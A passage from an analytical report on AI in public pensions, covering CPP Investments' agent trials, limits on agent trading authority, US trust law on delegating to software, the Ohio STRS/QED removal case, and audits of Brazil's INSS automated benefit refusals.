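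Since March the fund has used AI more widely, but it hasn't visibly given its agents more authority. In May Tangen told the committee that all 680 employees used AI daily, and that a self-reported productivity gain of over 20% came from people using it as a tool, not from replacing them. In June one of the fund's engineers described a system of agents that screens companies for risks such as supply-chain disruption and passes warnings to analysts, according to King's *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (2026). By September, 70% of employees were using Claude Code, a programming tool, and 200 were building agents, according to Dagens PS's *Världens största fond spår hårdare tider efter rekordvinst*. The fund did not announce in any of these accounts that agents had begun to make investment decisions.

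### CPP Investments' five gates

CPP Investments, which invests the money of the Canada Pension Plan, a national public pension, has published more about how well its agents worked. CPP Investments' *Rethinking Work* describes trials on three investment tasks. The fund compared simple prompting, in which someone just asks a model for the answer, with a group of agents that organised the work among themselves and had to pass five "gates" in order. The examples in the last column of this table are invented:

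| Gate | What has to happen | Example from a performance report |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Specify the problem and its context | Explain why the fund trailed its benchmark in March |
| Input | Clean and validate the numbers | Convert every price to Canadian dollars |
| Model | Develop or run the analysis and flag uncertainties | Calculate returns day by day |
| Validate | Cross-check the results | Repeat the calculation with a second model |
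| Narrate | Document every decision | List the data, method and assumptions |

Adding more agents didn't reliably improve the results. Precise instructions and strict checks worked better. One rule required all calculations to match within five basis points, which on a $522 million portfolio would still allow a gap of $261,000. The agents also had to write down each assumption and pass it on, because otherwise a model might work in US dollars at the first step and in euros by the third.

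People made the most difference at the first and third gates, where they framed the problem and chose the method. Without them, the agents tended to drift. LACERA and Tampa, however, concentrate their human checks on finished drafts, where a reviewer could confirm every figure in an analysis that had answered the wrong question.

### Reconciling a portfolio with planted errors

The first task was position reconciliation, checking a fund's record of its investments against the records of its custodian and trading partners. CPP Investments gave the AI models a $522 million portfolio with hidden errors: wrong prices, calculation mistakes and missed corporate actions, such as an unrecorded share split. With simple prompting, the models disagreed with one another and missed critical errors.

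The fund then required a confidence rating for each of the AI's findings, and a person reviewed any finding rated below 70%. Two models also cross-checked each other. CPP Investments reports that the confidence ratings and data checks together raised accuracy by 45%. At best, the AI caught 83% of the planted errors, and a higher share by dollar value.

The 45% gain has no stated baseline. If accuracy means the share of errors caught and the final figure was 83%, the starting figure would have been about 57% if the gain was relative, or 38% if it was in percentage points.

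The 83% is hard to interpret too, because the fund doesn't say how many errors it planted. If the system caught 5 out of 6, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to over 99%. If it caught 83 out of 100, the true rate would probably be between about 74% and 90%. The fund doesn't report false alarms either, which matters because a system that flagged every position would catch every error.

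Even in the best result, the AI missed 17% of the errors. The confidence threshold might not help with those. If the AI accepted a wrong price, it presumably had no finding to rate, so nothing would have sent that price to a person. The threshold also works only if the stated confidence is accurate. If the AI assigns 90% confidence to 100 findings and 30 are wrong, all 30 skip review.

According to CPP Investments, the trials compared two ways of using AI, although *CPP Investments on how AI redefines core investing roles and processes*, based on an interview with the fund's chief operating officer, Jon Webster, describes them as a contest between agents and traditional processes. The fund gives no score for its own staff on the same portfolio. The AI's 83% is a good reason to give it more of this work if staff normally catch 70% of such errors, but not if they catch 95%.

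The fund also designed the test and graded the results itself. It could plant only the kinds of error it had thought of, in a portfolio worth less than a thousandth of the C$863.6 billion that CPP Investments (2026) held at the end of June. To its credit, it published the failures along with the successes. It concluded that the AI worked best as a first reviewer, with people reviewing after it. This is more cautious than the fund's general scheme, which places reconciliation among the tasks where AI does the work and people handle only the exceptions.

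### Performance attribution and the tariff scenario

The second task was performance attribution, or working out which decisions caused a fund's gains and losses. Given a clear problem, clean data and an explicit method, the AI wrote the code, ran the calculation and explained the result. People framed the problem and verified the answer. CPP Investments says processing time fell dramatically, but gives neither the times nor an error rate.

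The main risk was that the AI would choose the wrong method, such as a monthly calculation when the task needed a daily one. For example, suppose a portfolio starts the month with 60% in shares and the rest in cash. Halfway through, the manager raises the proportion in shares to 80%. Shares then fall by 5%, and the portfolio loses 4%. A monthly calculation based on the opening 60% explains only 3 percentage points of that loss. The other point came from the manager's decision to buy just before the fall, but even if every sum were correct, the board could blame it on bad luck or a poor choice of shares.

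For the third task, the AI had to estimate how restrictions on semiconductor exports would affect a global portfolio like the fund's own. Without clear framing by people, it produced nonsense, sometimes showing gains where there should have been losses. Once people helped frame the problem, it estimated a fall of 1.82%, which would be about C$15.7 billion across CPP Investments' entire fund.

CPP Investments calls this result credible because it matched analysts' expectations and past experience, but the trial had no actual outcome to compare it with. Agreement with analysts shows that the AI could reach their answer with their help, and people who already expected a fall of about that size may have framed the problem in a way that led the AI to that answer.

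Webster makes a better case for the tool. He thinks the fund might use it to run more scenarios and look at unusual cases that staff couldn't have considered before, though he doesn't think improving the existing scenarios would be enough to make the fund a better investor. In the unusual cases, however, analysts are least likely to have an expectation to check the tool's answer against.

### The forecast for portfolio construction

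CPP Investments made a much bolder forecast alongside these trials. Analysts now recommend investments, portfolio managers decide and risk teams validate. The fund expected that within 12 to 18 months AI would combine information across all asset types, evaluate risk and test scenarios at the same time, removing many of the boundaries between those jobs. The fund had published this forecast by late November 2025, so the 18 months end by May 2027.

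It isn't clear that the fund is on course. In January 2026 Webster said the fund wasn't yet ready to overhaul its structure, and that it was "premature" to say which human work would become more valuable. He also pointed out that the technology can give different outputs from the same inputs, which makes it hard to build a reliable system.

The fund was later reported to be laying off dozens of employees who invest in shares and planning to double its hedge fund investments to $160 billion, according to the Canadian Shield Institute's *Canada's Pensions Are Making Moves* (2026). The institute suggests that the fund may simply pay other people to trade shares on its behalf. That would move decisions from staff to outside managers, so the layoffs don't show that AI had merged anyone's work.

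The trials provide little support for the forecast in any case, because AI did not construct a portfolio in any of them. It checked records, explained past returns and estimated one possible loss.

### Routine records and rare crises

An AI system could do all of that well for years and still fail in a market crash. If a crash has a 5% chance of starting in any year, a system that has worked well for five years has a 77% chance of never having been through one. It would also take many crashes to establish that a system handles them well. After 1,000 ordinary days without a serious error, staff could be 95% confident that the system fails on no more than about 3 such days in 1,000. After three crashes without a serious error, they could be 95% confident only that it fails in no more than about 63% of crashes.

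The next crash may also differ from earlier ones. Tangen says that the Norwegian fund's ten largest holdings might once have included an oil company, a retailer, a bank and an insurer. Now they are essentially all technology companies with the same risks, and they make up 25% of its shares, according to Dagens PS. In Digi.no's *Tangen*, he says it is new that one thing could damage so many holdings at once. The fund estimates that a broad fall in AI companies could cut its value by a third, and Tangen doesn't rule out an 80% fall like the one after 1929. A model fitted to decades in which the largest companies faced different risks would have few examples of such a crash to learn from.

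Crises matter especially to this fund because it tries to profit from them. Norges Bank Investment Management plans to change the fund's allocation occasionally, when an abnormally large market disruption forces other investors to sell. Three years of placing routine trades cheaply wouldn't show that an agent could judge when to make such a change.

People have short track records in crashes too. A manager with a 30-year career may have worked through only three or four. People's allocation decisions also reduced the fund's return relative to its benchmark in 2023–2025. But someone who has never worked through a crash can at least recognise that and ask for advice. CPP Investments tries to get similar behaviour from AI with its confidence threshold, but it tested the threshold on bookkeeping errors, not on a crash.

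### Limits by size and reversibility

Supporters of giving AI more authority don't have to show that an agent would handle a market crash well if they can limit how much it could lose. For example, a fund could let an agent trade only large listed shares, change the fund's holdings by at most $10 million a day, and stop after five days unless a person renewed its authority. The agent could then trade at most $50 million before renewal, and if everything it bought fell by 20%, the fund would lose $10 million, or 0.002% of a $500 billion portfolio.

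Under this approach, an agent's authority also depends on how easily its decisions can be reversed. The fund could sell listed shares bought by mistake within a day or two. If an agent mistakenly bought a $1 billion office building, finding a buyer might take months, and selling at 10% below the purchase price would lose the fund $100 million. An agent might therefore be allowed to trade listed shares long before it could buy property or commit money to a private equity fund, however good its record was.

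The limits have to cover all the agents together. If 200 agents each had a limit of $50 million and ran on the same model, they could all buy the same shares and move $10 billion without any of them exceeding its limit.

A trade can also become harder to reverse during a crash, when there are few buyers. The Norwegian fund is so large that its own sales could push prices down further. In September Tangen and the governor of the central bank warned the finance ministry about how quickly the fund could sell in a crisis, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). An agent's allowance should therefore shrink when markets become disorderly, and staff need enough practice to take over its work then.

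Existing limits on the whole fund are too loose for this purpose. The Norwegian finance ministry's limit of 1.25 percentage points of expected relative volatility comes to about NOK 284 billion on a fund of NOK 22,683 billion, which is far too much to entrust to a new agent. The fund also says the limit concerns deviations "under normal market conditions", so it gives little protection in the crises that the objection is about.

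A cap on trades also does not limit losses from missed warnings. If an agent screens 7,000 companies and overlooks fraud at one of them, the fund keeps its shares in that company and could lose the whole holding, even if the agent makes no trades. To find such mistakes, staff would have to examine a sample of the companies the agent passed as safe.

Size and reversibility justify stricter limits on AI authority over benefit claims than the dollar amounts suggest. A disability pension of $40,000 a year would be trivial as a trade, but the fund can spread a $10 million trading loss across all its members, whereas the county mechanic would bear the loss from a wrong refusal himself. The pension system can reverse the refusal and pay the arrears, but if he had sold his house during the year he waited, the arrears wouldn't get it back.

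## Who is answerable when an automated recommendation is wrong

Even after the mechanic received his arrears, someone would still have to answer for the wrong refusal. At LACERA, it would be the employee who approved the decision. In Finland, it would be the institution that wrote the processing rules and adopted the system. If a fund had let an AI agent act within limits, nobody would have approved the individual decision, so the people who set the limits would presumably have to answer for it.

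Outside investment managers make thousands of decisions that a pension fund's trustees never see, and American law has rules for who answers when a manager gets one wrong. Those rules assume that the fund can sue whoever receives the authority, so a board may not be able to rely on them when it hands decisions to software, which cannot be sued.

### The law of prudent delegation

In 1959 the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, still said that a trustee could not let someone else select investments. Trustees could delegate routine tasks, but the Restatement said there was no clear line between these and the tasks they had to do themselves.

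Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that states began to adopt in the 1990s, reversed this rule. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1995) reproduces the section with its official comment. A trustee can delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skills could. She must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's work. ("Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts for another, not an AI agent.) The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to follow the terms, and by accepting the work comes under the jurisdiction of the state's courts. A trustee who has met her own obligations is not liable for what the agent decides.

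According to the comment, a trustee might delegate to "a knave or an incompetent". The release from liability is fair to beneficiaries only because the agent is then responsible to the trust, and the trustee can enforce the terms on the beneficiaries' behalf.

Lawyers from all 50 states drafted a model act for public pension systems in 1997, but fiduciary law still varies widely from state to state, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public sector retirement plans* (2017). Wyoming adopted the model as the *Uniform Management of Public Employee Retirement Systems Act* (Wyoming Legislature, 2005). Its delegation rules closely follow section 9, except that the agent also owes a duty directly to the system's members and beneficiaries. A trustee who breaches the act is personally liable for the resulting losses, and a court can remove her. The court has to judge her decision by the facts at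 the time she made it.

### Why a program cannot take the manager's place

If a board lets an AI agent trade up to $50 million of listed shares, the trustees can do most of what section 9 requires. They can choose the system carefully by testing it, but they would struggle with the version of this rule in the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019). It requires an inquiry into an agent's experience, performance history, professional licensing and insurance against errors, and a program has no licence or insurance policy, though it can have a performance history.

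The trustees can set firmer limits for an automated system than for a human manager, because other software can block any trade above the limit. They can also review the system's work in more detail if it records every step, as CPP Investments tried to ensure with its five gates. But they may not notice when the system changes. A human manager that replaced its whole investment team would probably tell its clients, and a careful board would then reconsider the contract. A vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name or screen. Staff who tested the old model would need to know about the new one so that they could repeat the tests.

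The rest of section 9 makes no sense for a program. Software cannot owe the fund a duty of care, and a judgment against it would be worthless because it has no money and no legal existence. The Wyoming Legislature defined both a trustee and a fiduciary as a "person", which in law can include a company but not software. It did not define "agent", and neither law mentions software, so a court might have to settle the point. The natural reading, though, is that a program is a tool, and that when a board uses one, its trustees and staff make the decision themselves rather than delegate it.

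On that reading, the trustees lose the protection from liability that delegation gives them. They are not liable for a bad trade by a manager they chose and monitored with care, but if their own software makes the same trade, they have to defend their use of it.

Trustees would not be liable merely because a program's trade lost money. Suppose the program buys long-term bonds and interest rates then rise unexpectedly. If staff had tested the program and checked its data, probably nobody has breached a duty, and the fund bears the loss. If the program had used last year's yields by mistake and nobody had compared them with the source, the trustees would be in a weaker position. Wyoming requires them to make "a reasonable effort to verify facts" relevant to an investment.

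The old rule against delegating discretionary tasks resembles Finland's test for automated decisions. American lawyers abandoned the rule because the line between discretionary and other tasks was often arbitrary, and because beneficiaries could gain from an agent's specialised skills. The line is just as hard to draw for software, which may also have useful capabilities. But a fund can hold a manager to the terms of the delegation, which it can't do with a program. The case for keeping discretionary decisions from software is therefore stronger than the case was for keeping them from professional managers.

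Boards also need to word their own rules carefully. In Wyoming, trustees can limit what the system's director may delegate. If using software doesn't count as delegation, such a limit might not cover it, so a board that wanted to approve every automated refusal of benefits would have to mention software explicitly.

### Whether the vendor or the employee fills the gap

A program can't owe a pension fund a legal duty of care, so a fund that wants that protection can delegate to a company that runs the program. The company is then the fund's legal agent and owes it the same care whether an analyst or a model picked the shares. The trustees still have to ask how the company uses AI, but they can sue it if it breaches its duty.

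A vendor that only licenses software to the fund's staff has obligations mainly under its contract, and software contracts often cap what the vendor has to pay. Suppose staff move $200 million on a tool's recommendation, the investment loses 15%, or $30 million, and they discover that the tool had misread the data. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $400,000, the fund can recover at most about 1.3% of the loss from the vendor.

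Such a cap might not hold in Wyoming, where anyone who gives paid investment advice about a system's assets is a fiduciary and any agreement to limit a fiduciary's liability for breaching the act is void. A company that sold the fund a tool for deciding how much to hold in bonds might well count as a fiduciary, but the maker of a general chatbot that an analyst asked about bonds probably wouldn't.

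Trustees have to consider any limits on the vendor's liability before they sign a contract. According to the comment in Colorado Revised Statutes, a trustee could not prudently accept a clause that left the trust without recourse against "reckless mismanagement". A cap on liability may be reasonable for a tool that summarises minutes but hard to defend for one that moves $200 million. Vendors may refuse to offer better terms, and a small fund has little bargaining power. The board could treat a refusal as a sign that the vendor lacks confidence in its product, though it may only mean that the vendor's lawyers are cautious.

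Hiring several firms may not help either. Arkansas law, as published by FindLaw, discourages trustees from giving investment functions to a single agent and requires "extraordinary care and caution" if they do. But if a fund hired ten managers and all of them relied on the same company's model, the fund would still depend on a single supplier, and it would have no contract with that supplier.

The employee who accepted the recommendation could also be answerable. LACERA's policy and CalSTRS's draft principles both make staff responsible for work they do with AI. This is fair when the employee could have found the mistake, as the investigator could by opening the mechanic's file. But an analyst can't see inside a vendor's model, and if her managers give her 60 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. The people who bought the model and set her workload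 are more responsible for the result than she is.

Wyoming's definition of a fiduciary depends mostly on who has authority over the pension system or its money. A chief investment officer fits the definition, and a clerk who releases automated benefit letters probably doesn't. Few people in either job could repay $30 million. Wyoming lets trustees and systems insure themselves against liability for a breach, so trustees may most fear being removed from the board and having to explain themselves in public.

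A member claiming a benefit doesn't have to work out who was at fault. If the board wrongly refuses the mechanic a pension, he challenges the board's decision, and the system owes him the pension whether the mistake came from the doctor, the examiner or the software. The system can try to recover its costs from the vendor later. His protection is an appeal to someone with the power to change the decision, which Finland provides even for decisions it automates.

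The law of delegation doesn't require a person to approve every decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI system can earn authority as an employee does. The authority stays with the people who run the system, so they have more to answer for when a fund raises the limits on what the system can decide.

### QED and the Ohio teachers' fund

All of these rules assume that trustees choose outside firms for the members' benefit. At the State Teachers Retirement System of Ohio (STRS), a judge found that two trustees had been working for a firm that wanted the fund's money. The firm's proposal relied on AI.

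STRS has more than half a million members. Many retirees were angry that it had suspended the yearly increase in their pensions while paying bonuses to its investment staff. In 2020 QED Technologies, a startup, approached the fund with a plan that it said would improve returns. Jonathan Tremmel had founded QED the year before, and he worked with Seth Metcalf, a former deputy state treasurer.

According to the ruling quoted in the Herald-Star's *Ex-retirement board members banned from serving*, QED would use AI, machine learning and the Ohio Supercomputer to match the returns of market indexes. It would earn extra income through automated trading and total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank pays the fund whatever an index earns in exchange for regular payments, so the fund gets the market's return without buying the shares and can use most of its cash for something else.

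Rudy Fichtenbaum, then running for the board, wrote that a solution proposed by trustee Wade Steen would earn an additional $4 billion a year. The attorney general's complaint, State of Ohio (2024), links this claim to QED and alleges that the two men wanted to give it about $65 billion. On that sum, $4 billion would be an extra 6.2 percentage points a year. By comparison, CalPERS's staff assume they can add 0.8 percentage points if they use all the risk their board allows.

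Another trustee, Robert Stein, asked the investment staff to look at the plan. Matthew Worley, who ran STRS's alternative investments, spent two months on it and turned it down as too vague and risky. He later testified that in 30 years at STRS he had never otherwise seen trustees pitch a specific investment. QED had no clients or track record, had not registered as an investment adviser, and did not own the technology it needed, according to State of Ohio. Tremmel had less than five years' investment experience. These problems were mostly ordinary. Under a rule like Kansas's, QED would have been a poor choice of agent even if people had placed every trade.

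In December 2020 Steen, Stein and a third trustee tried again with a memo under their names, which urged a partnership with "OhioAI" and asked the board to delegate all matters concerning it to the Investment Committee. The file's metadata showed that Metcalf had edited it last. The board hired Cliffwater, an investment adviser, to examine QED, and in early 2021 Cliffwater recommended having nothing more to do with it. Cliffwater knew of no other institution that used the strategy and warned that it raised "basic fiduciary issues for the board".

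Steen, Stein and Fichtenbaum, who was by then a trustee, still presented the idea to the full board in November 2021. Steen and Fichtenbaum would not or could not say who owned QED. Steen suggested that the attorney general appoint a special counsel to negotiate the partnership, which would apparently have cut STRS's staff and consultants out of the negotiations. Other trustees objected so strongly that the board never voted on the plan.

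The governor removed Steen in May 2023, citing his attendance and his advocacy for one investment firm, according to the Toledo Blade (2024). Steen sued and won his seat back a year later. In May 2024 the governor received a memo alleging corruption, which STRS employees had written anonymously. Attorney General Dave Yost sued within days to remove Steen and Fichtenbaum.

In a judgment signed on 18 February 2026, Judge Karen Held Phipps of the Franklin County Court of Common Pleas removed Fichtenbaum, who had become the board's chair, with immediate effect. She also permanently barred him and Steen, whose term had ended in 2024, from serving on the board. Yost announced the judgment the next day.

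The judgment was based on secret dealing for a private firm, not on the use of AI. WCPO's *Judge removes retired teachers' pension fund leaders from board after corruption trial* reports that Phipps found the two men had breached their duty of loyalty by acting for QED, Metcalf and Tremmel without disclosing it. QED's associates had told Steen what questions to ask and given him documents to propose. News 5 Cleveland's *Disciplinary complaint filed against investment firm* reports that Metcalf testified, "I am writing content as though I am Mr. Steen." Phipps called the return of pension increases a worthy goal, but wrote that members "had every right to know" that the information about QED came from QED.

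She could have reached the same result if QED had wanted to hire human traders or build hotels. In the Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Yost on Ruling in STRS Case* (2026), Yost accuses the men of deception and doesn't mention AI. QED's system never traded the fund's money, so the case doesn't show how well it would have worked.

The men's lawyers argued that neither stood to gain, that the plan had harmed nobody because it never went ahead, and that they had not really proposed $65 billion. The state disputed the last point. WCPO's *A judge removed its leaders in a corruption trial* printed a statement in which Steen denied being QED's agent and said he had gone to the firm for analysis that STRS staff were not providing. He warned that the ruling would stop trustees from seeking outside expertise, but Phipps objected to the secrecy and favouritism. Trustees who hear only from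 staff do have trouble checking what they are told, but they can hire an adviser openly, as the board did with Cliffwater.

Trustees may soon get some of their questions from AI tools, as in one scenario CalSTRS's board discussed. Using such a tool is nothing like what Steen did, but if its vendor also wanted to sell the fund something, members would have the same reason to know where the questions came from.

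WYSU's *Judge removes chair, former member from Ohio teachers' pension fund board* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately but could be appealed. Steen said he was considering an appeal, and it isn't clear whether either man has filed one. Metcalf and Tremmel were not on trial. In August a watchdog group asked the Ohio Supreme Court to investigate whether Metcalf, a lawyer, should lose his licence. So far the trustees have been held responsible for the affair, but the vendor has not.

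### What supervisors and shareholders expect of boards

British supervisors have been more explicit about software than American legislators. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pensions, including those of public employees, said in June 2025 that trustees must understand the role of AI in the industry (Duckmanton, 2026, *TPR highlights AI benefits, but issues a note of caution too*). Its *AI plan*, published in May 2026, makes trustees and scheme managers answerable for delegated work too. In the words of IPE, a trade publication, responsibility "cannot be delegated to technology providers". Trustees and managers need to know where their providers use AI, and to test and monitor systems before and after launch.

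This seems to contradict section 9, which releases a careful trustee from liability for an agent's decisions. The two are consistent if accountability means having to explain what went wrong and put it right, whether or not the trustee also has to pay for it.

The regulator followed the plan with detailed guidance on 29 October 2026. According to Mayer Brown, the guidance adds nothing to trustees' legal duties. For each significant use of AI, trustees should be able to say who is accountable, how a person can challenge and override its decisions, and what happens if the system fails. A board could easily neglect to plan for failure. If software has calculated a scheme's pensions for ten years, the staff who used to calculate them by hand may all have left.

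Tapper (2026) reports in *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own* that trustees don't need to be experts, but should understand enough to challenge how others use AI. He also cites a survey by Aon, a consultancy, in which 76% of 61 British defined-benefit schemes reported some use of AI by trustees. Many boards therefore have to answer questions about their own use of AI as well as their providers'.

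EIOPA, the EU's supervisor for insurance and occupational pensions, has so far given less guidance that applies directly to pension boards. Its August 2025 opinion on AI covers human oversight, record-keeping and whether people can explain a system's results (EIOPA, 2025). The opinion interprets insurance law, creates no new requirements, and excludes any system that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A public pension board could borrow ideas from it, but the board's obligations come from the AI Act, the GDPR and national law.

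Some American funds now expect the directors of companies they invest in to oversee AI properly. CalPERS's voting guidelines of April 2026 let it withhold votes from director nominees if there is evidence of "failed and/or insufficient oversight of AI-related risks", according to Ervine's *Voting Guidelines* (2026). San Francisco's employee retirement system may vote against directors if poor oversight or management of AI has caused "material harm to shareholders", as Responsible Investor's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings* reports. CalPERS's test is closer to Wyoming's test for pension trustees because it concerns how well directors did their job, whether or not there was a loss.

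## Whether people decide benefit claims more accurately than automated systems

A claimant may know who must answer for a wrong refusal without knowing how likely one is. LACERA's promise that people make the decisions is worth more to her if people are also more accurate than software. If software is more accurate, she could be refused a pension that it would have correctly granted. Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS), which runs the country's main public pension scheme, decides many claims automatically, and auditors have measured error rates for refusals by both its staff and its software.

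### How INSS decides a claim automatically

People apply to INSS through an app, a website or a telephone line. They answer set questions and can attach documents under headings such as proof of a stable union, an unmarried partnership that Brazilian law recognises. According to INSS's internal audit, *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), the software combines the answers with the claimant's entries in a national register of jobs, pay and contributions, and with other government databases. It also notes anything particular about the claim that might affect the decision. INSS calls each combination of these details a "scenario" and sets in advance what the software should do with it.

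If the register shows that a woman is old enough and has contributed for long enough, the software can calculate and grant her pension. If one of her answers rules the claim out, the software can refuse it immediately, sometimes without checking the register. It can also ask her for a missing document. Staff handle the rest, which the Brazilian news agency Folhapress describes as claims with complicated documents.

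Machine learning helps INSS choose which claims to handle without a person. One tool groups pending claims by similarity to find scenarios that INSS could automate, and another then carries out the action assigned to each scenario. Finland's test of discretion is whether a case needs judgement. Grouping claims by similarity does not establish this, because two similar claims may both need judgement.

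In October 2025 INSS's auditors found 536 active scenarios for the six kinds of benefit they examined, listed only by names and abbreviations. INSS had no document that described them all. In the first half of 2025 the software closed 543,419 claims for these benefits and refused 280,231 of them, slightly more than half. INSS wanted software to decide 55% of all benefit claims by the end of that year.

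### The audit court's two error rates

Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), found that 13.2% of the benefit refusals staff issued in 2023 were wrong, as were 10.94% of the automatic refusals from January to May 2024. Aroldo Cedraz, the minister who led the case, considered both rates too high.

Both percentages are shares of refusals, not of all claims. Imenes (2025), in the newspaper Correio da Manhã, quotes Cedraz as saying that the court assessed claims refused by staff in 2023 and claims refused automatically in early 2024. About 109 in every 1,000 automatic refusals were wrong. If the software refused about half of the claims it decided in 2024, as it did in 2025, about 56 in every 1,000 of its decisions were wrong refusals.

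Imenes also adds the two rates together, and the headline gives the sum, 24.14%, as the share of INSS's refusals that are wrong. The rates have different denominators, so they can't be added. If staff and software each refused 1,000 claims, about 241 of the 2,000 refusals would be wrong, or 12.1%. The combined rate must lie between 10.94% and 13.2%, however the refusals are split between staff and software.

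It is tempting to conclude that software refuses claims a little more accurately than people do. But the court compared different periods, and probably different kinds of claim. It warned that automation tends to leave staff with a higher concentration of difficult cases. Staff could then have the higher error rate overall even if they were better at every kind of claim, as in this invented example:

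| Refusals | Staff: share of their refusals | Staff: wrong | Software: share of its refusals | Software: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40% | 3% | 90% | 9.6% |
| Difficult | 60% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| All | 100% | 13.2% | 100% | 10.94% |

In this example, the totals are exactly those the court reported, and a claimant should always prefer a person. One could as easily invent numbers with the same totals where she should always prefer the software, so we can't tell from the totals alone which she should choose.

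The software's lead over staff is also uncertain. Folhapress reports that a further 28.64% of the automatic refusals contained inconsistencies that could have made them wrong, but gives no such figure for staff. If only 8% of these were wrong, the software's rate of wrong refusals would rise to 13.2% and its lead would disappear.

The staff's rate also does not show how well people can decide when they have time. INSS paid staff more for meeting productivity targets based on the number of claims they finished. Cedraz said this could lead them to refuse a claim because that seemed quicker. In the court's survey, 73% of staff agreed that their workload made it hard to keep up with changes in pension law, which Brazil had overhauled in 2019. Some took legal questions to a WhatsApp group of colleagues because they got answers faster there than from the official support service.

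It isn't clear that automation gave staff the extra time for difficult claims that its supporters hope for. The software handled many of the easier claims, but the court told INSS to check whether its targets suited the harder work that remained.

INSS replied that it gets about 92% of its decisions right. Its quality programme had reviewed nearly 30,000 files in a year and upheld the decision in 91.8% of them, even where the file needed some correction. That figure presumably includes grants, so it doesn't contradict the court's rates for refusals. According to Imenes, the court also found that the programme's supervisors had wrongly upheld or rejected decisions in 7.5% of a sample.

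The court left out disability benefits, medical examinations and welfare payments. Its figures therefore don't show whether a person or a program would decide the county mechanic's back claim more accurately. This is the kind of claim people most want to decide themselves.

### Why the software refused people

INSS's internal audit gives a better idea of how automatic refusals go wrong. The auditors examined 261 automatic refusals of old-age, survivors' and other insured benefits from the first half of 2025, as well as 36 refusals of a special pension for children with disabilities caused by the Zika virus and 60 retirement pensions that the software had granted. INSS doesn't say how the auditors chose the files, so the results may not hold for the other half a million decisions.

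In 110 of the 261 refusals (42%), the outcome depended on an answer that conflicted with the claimant's documents or the register. The auditors say that INSS could have sent these claims to staff, asked for more evidence or granted them, and some would have failed anyway. For example, INSS refused one woman's maternity claim because she had answered that she hadn't stopped working. She had stopped, but the refusal was still correct because she wasn't insured at the time. The 42% is therefore not an error rate and should not be compared with the court's 10.94%.

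(The audit's own figures don't quite fit together. For survivors' pensions, it counts 37 files with conflicting information but 46 in which such information decided the refusal.)

INSS later reversed 15 of the 261 refusals, or 5.75%, after the claimants applied again. This probably undercounts the wrong refusals, because it leaves out people who were entitled but did not apply again. Altogether, 78 people made a new claim, one of them ten times in six months, which suggests that some automatic refusals returned work to the queue that automation was supposed to shorten.

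Many of the mistakes began with the questions on the application form. In one case, someone applied for a survivor's pension on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form established that the applicant was a representative, then asked, "What is your relationship to the deceased?" The representative, who was also the deceased's child but over 21, answered for themselves, and the software refused the claim. To get the 11-year-old's claim considered, the representative would have had to give a false answer about themselves. In another claim, the form recorded a one-year-old as legally emancipated.

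The form for the Zika pension included the question "Did you opt for B60?" with no explanation that B60 is INSS's internal code for that same pension. In 24 of the 36 refusals, the applicant had answered no.

A person who read the 11-year-old's file would probably have noticed his age, but a simple rule in the software could also have flagged it. The auditors recommended that the software compare a child's age with the minimum for emancipation. This check would cost less than having staff read every survivor's claim, and it would not be affected by fatigue.

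Stable unions are harder. Some claimants said they had no documents to prove one, then attached such documents. The software didn't read them, and in some cases INSS sent a letter saying the documents didn't prove the union. A rule could pass such claims to staff, but they would still have to decide whether a joint bank account and some family photographs were enough proof.

The software also refused claims that INSS's rules reserved for staff. Farm workers can declare their past work themselves, and if the government databases neither confirm nor contradict a period of work, staff are supposed to examine it. The auditors list nine claims that the software refused without this step. Two of the claimants would have qualified if they had been able to prove the missing years.

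Wrong entries in the databases can do similar harm. Olhar Digital's *INSS AI makes mistakes and causes unfair denials of benefits* (2025), which retells a report by the magazine Rest of World, describes a former farm worker, Josélia de Brito, whom the system recorded as a man and automatically refused a pension. Her recorded sex matters because women can claim a rural pension at 55 and men only at 60. Anyone who met her would presumably have spotted the mistake, though a clerk who saw only the same database might not have. This is a single case reported second-hand, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

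### Pensions that the software granted too low

A count of wrong refusals leaves out people who received a pension that was too small. The auditors found that in 49 of the 60 automatic grants, the pension differed from the estimate INSS had shown the claimant when she applied, with 29 lower and 20 higher. (The audit's summary says 50, apparently because it includes a claim that had no estimate.) The largest drop was from R$5,776 a month to R$2,539.

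A pension lower than the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, because the estimate may have been too generous. The estimate counted every period of work in the register, including those that still needed proof, while the software that granted the pension counted only the periods it treated as valid. But the claimants didn't get the chance to supply the missing proof before INSS settled the amount.

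On 10 June 2026, in ruling 1498/2026, the audit court found that this arrangement put speed ahead of the best benefit due to the claimant. According to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026), the court gave INSS up to 180 days to change its systems and procedures. Claimants are to receive the undisputed amount and formal notice of any unresolved entries that could increase it.

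Suppose the register shows that a woman has 20 undisputed years of work and four more that an employer reported late. The software leaves out the four years and grants her R$2,000 a month. Under the court's order, INSS would start paying that amount and tell her about the four years. If she could prove them with her old payslips, she would get R$2,300 a month for the rest of her life.

INSS's auditors had proposed in January that the software shouldn't grant a pension until the claimant supplied more documents or agreed to go ahead without them. The court's solution seems better for someone who has already stopped earning, because she doesn't have to wait for the smaller pension while she looks for evidence of the larger one. But it depends on a notice she can understand, and the letters in the auditors' sample were often vague.

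Staff might not have protected her either. INSS's rules require them to request missing evidence and allow at least 30 days for a reply, but these requests take time, and staff had targets to meet. In its earlier case, the court ordered INSS to match the points staff earn for making a request to the work involved.

Grupo JML adds that automation had only partly achieved its aims of shortening queues and waiting times. Claimants therefore lost some accuracy without always getting faster decisions. INSS had finished moving to newer systems in 2026, but the court saw too little evidence to say whether they worked better.

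### Robodebt and the wrong rule

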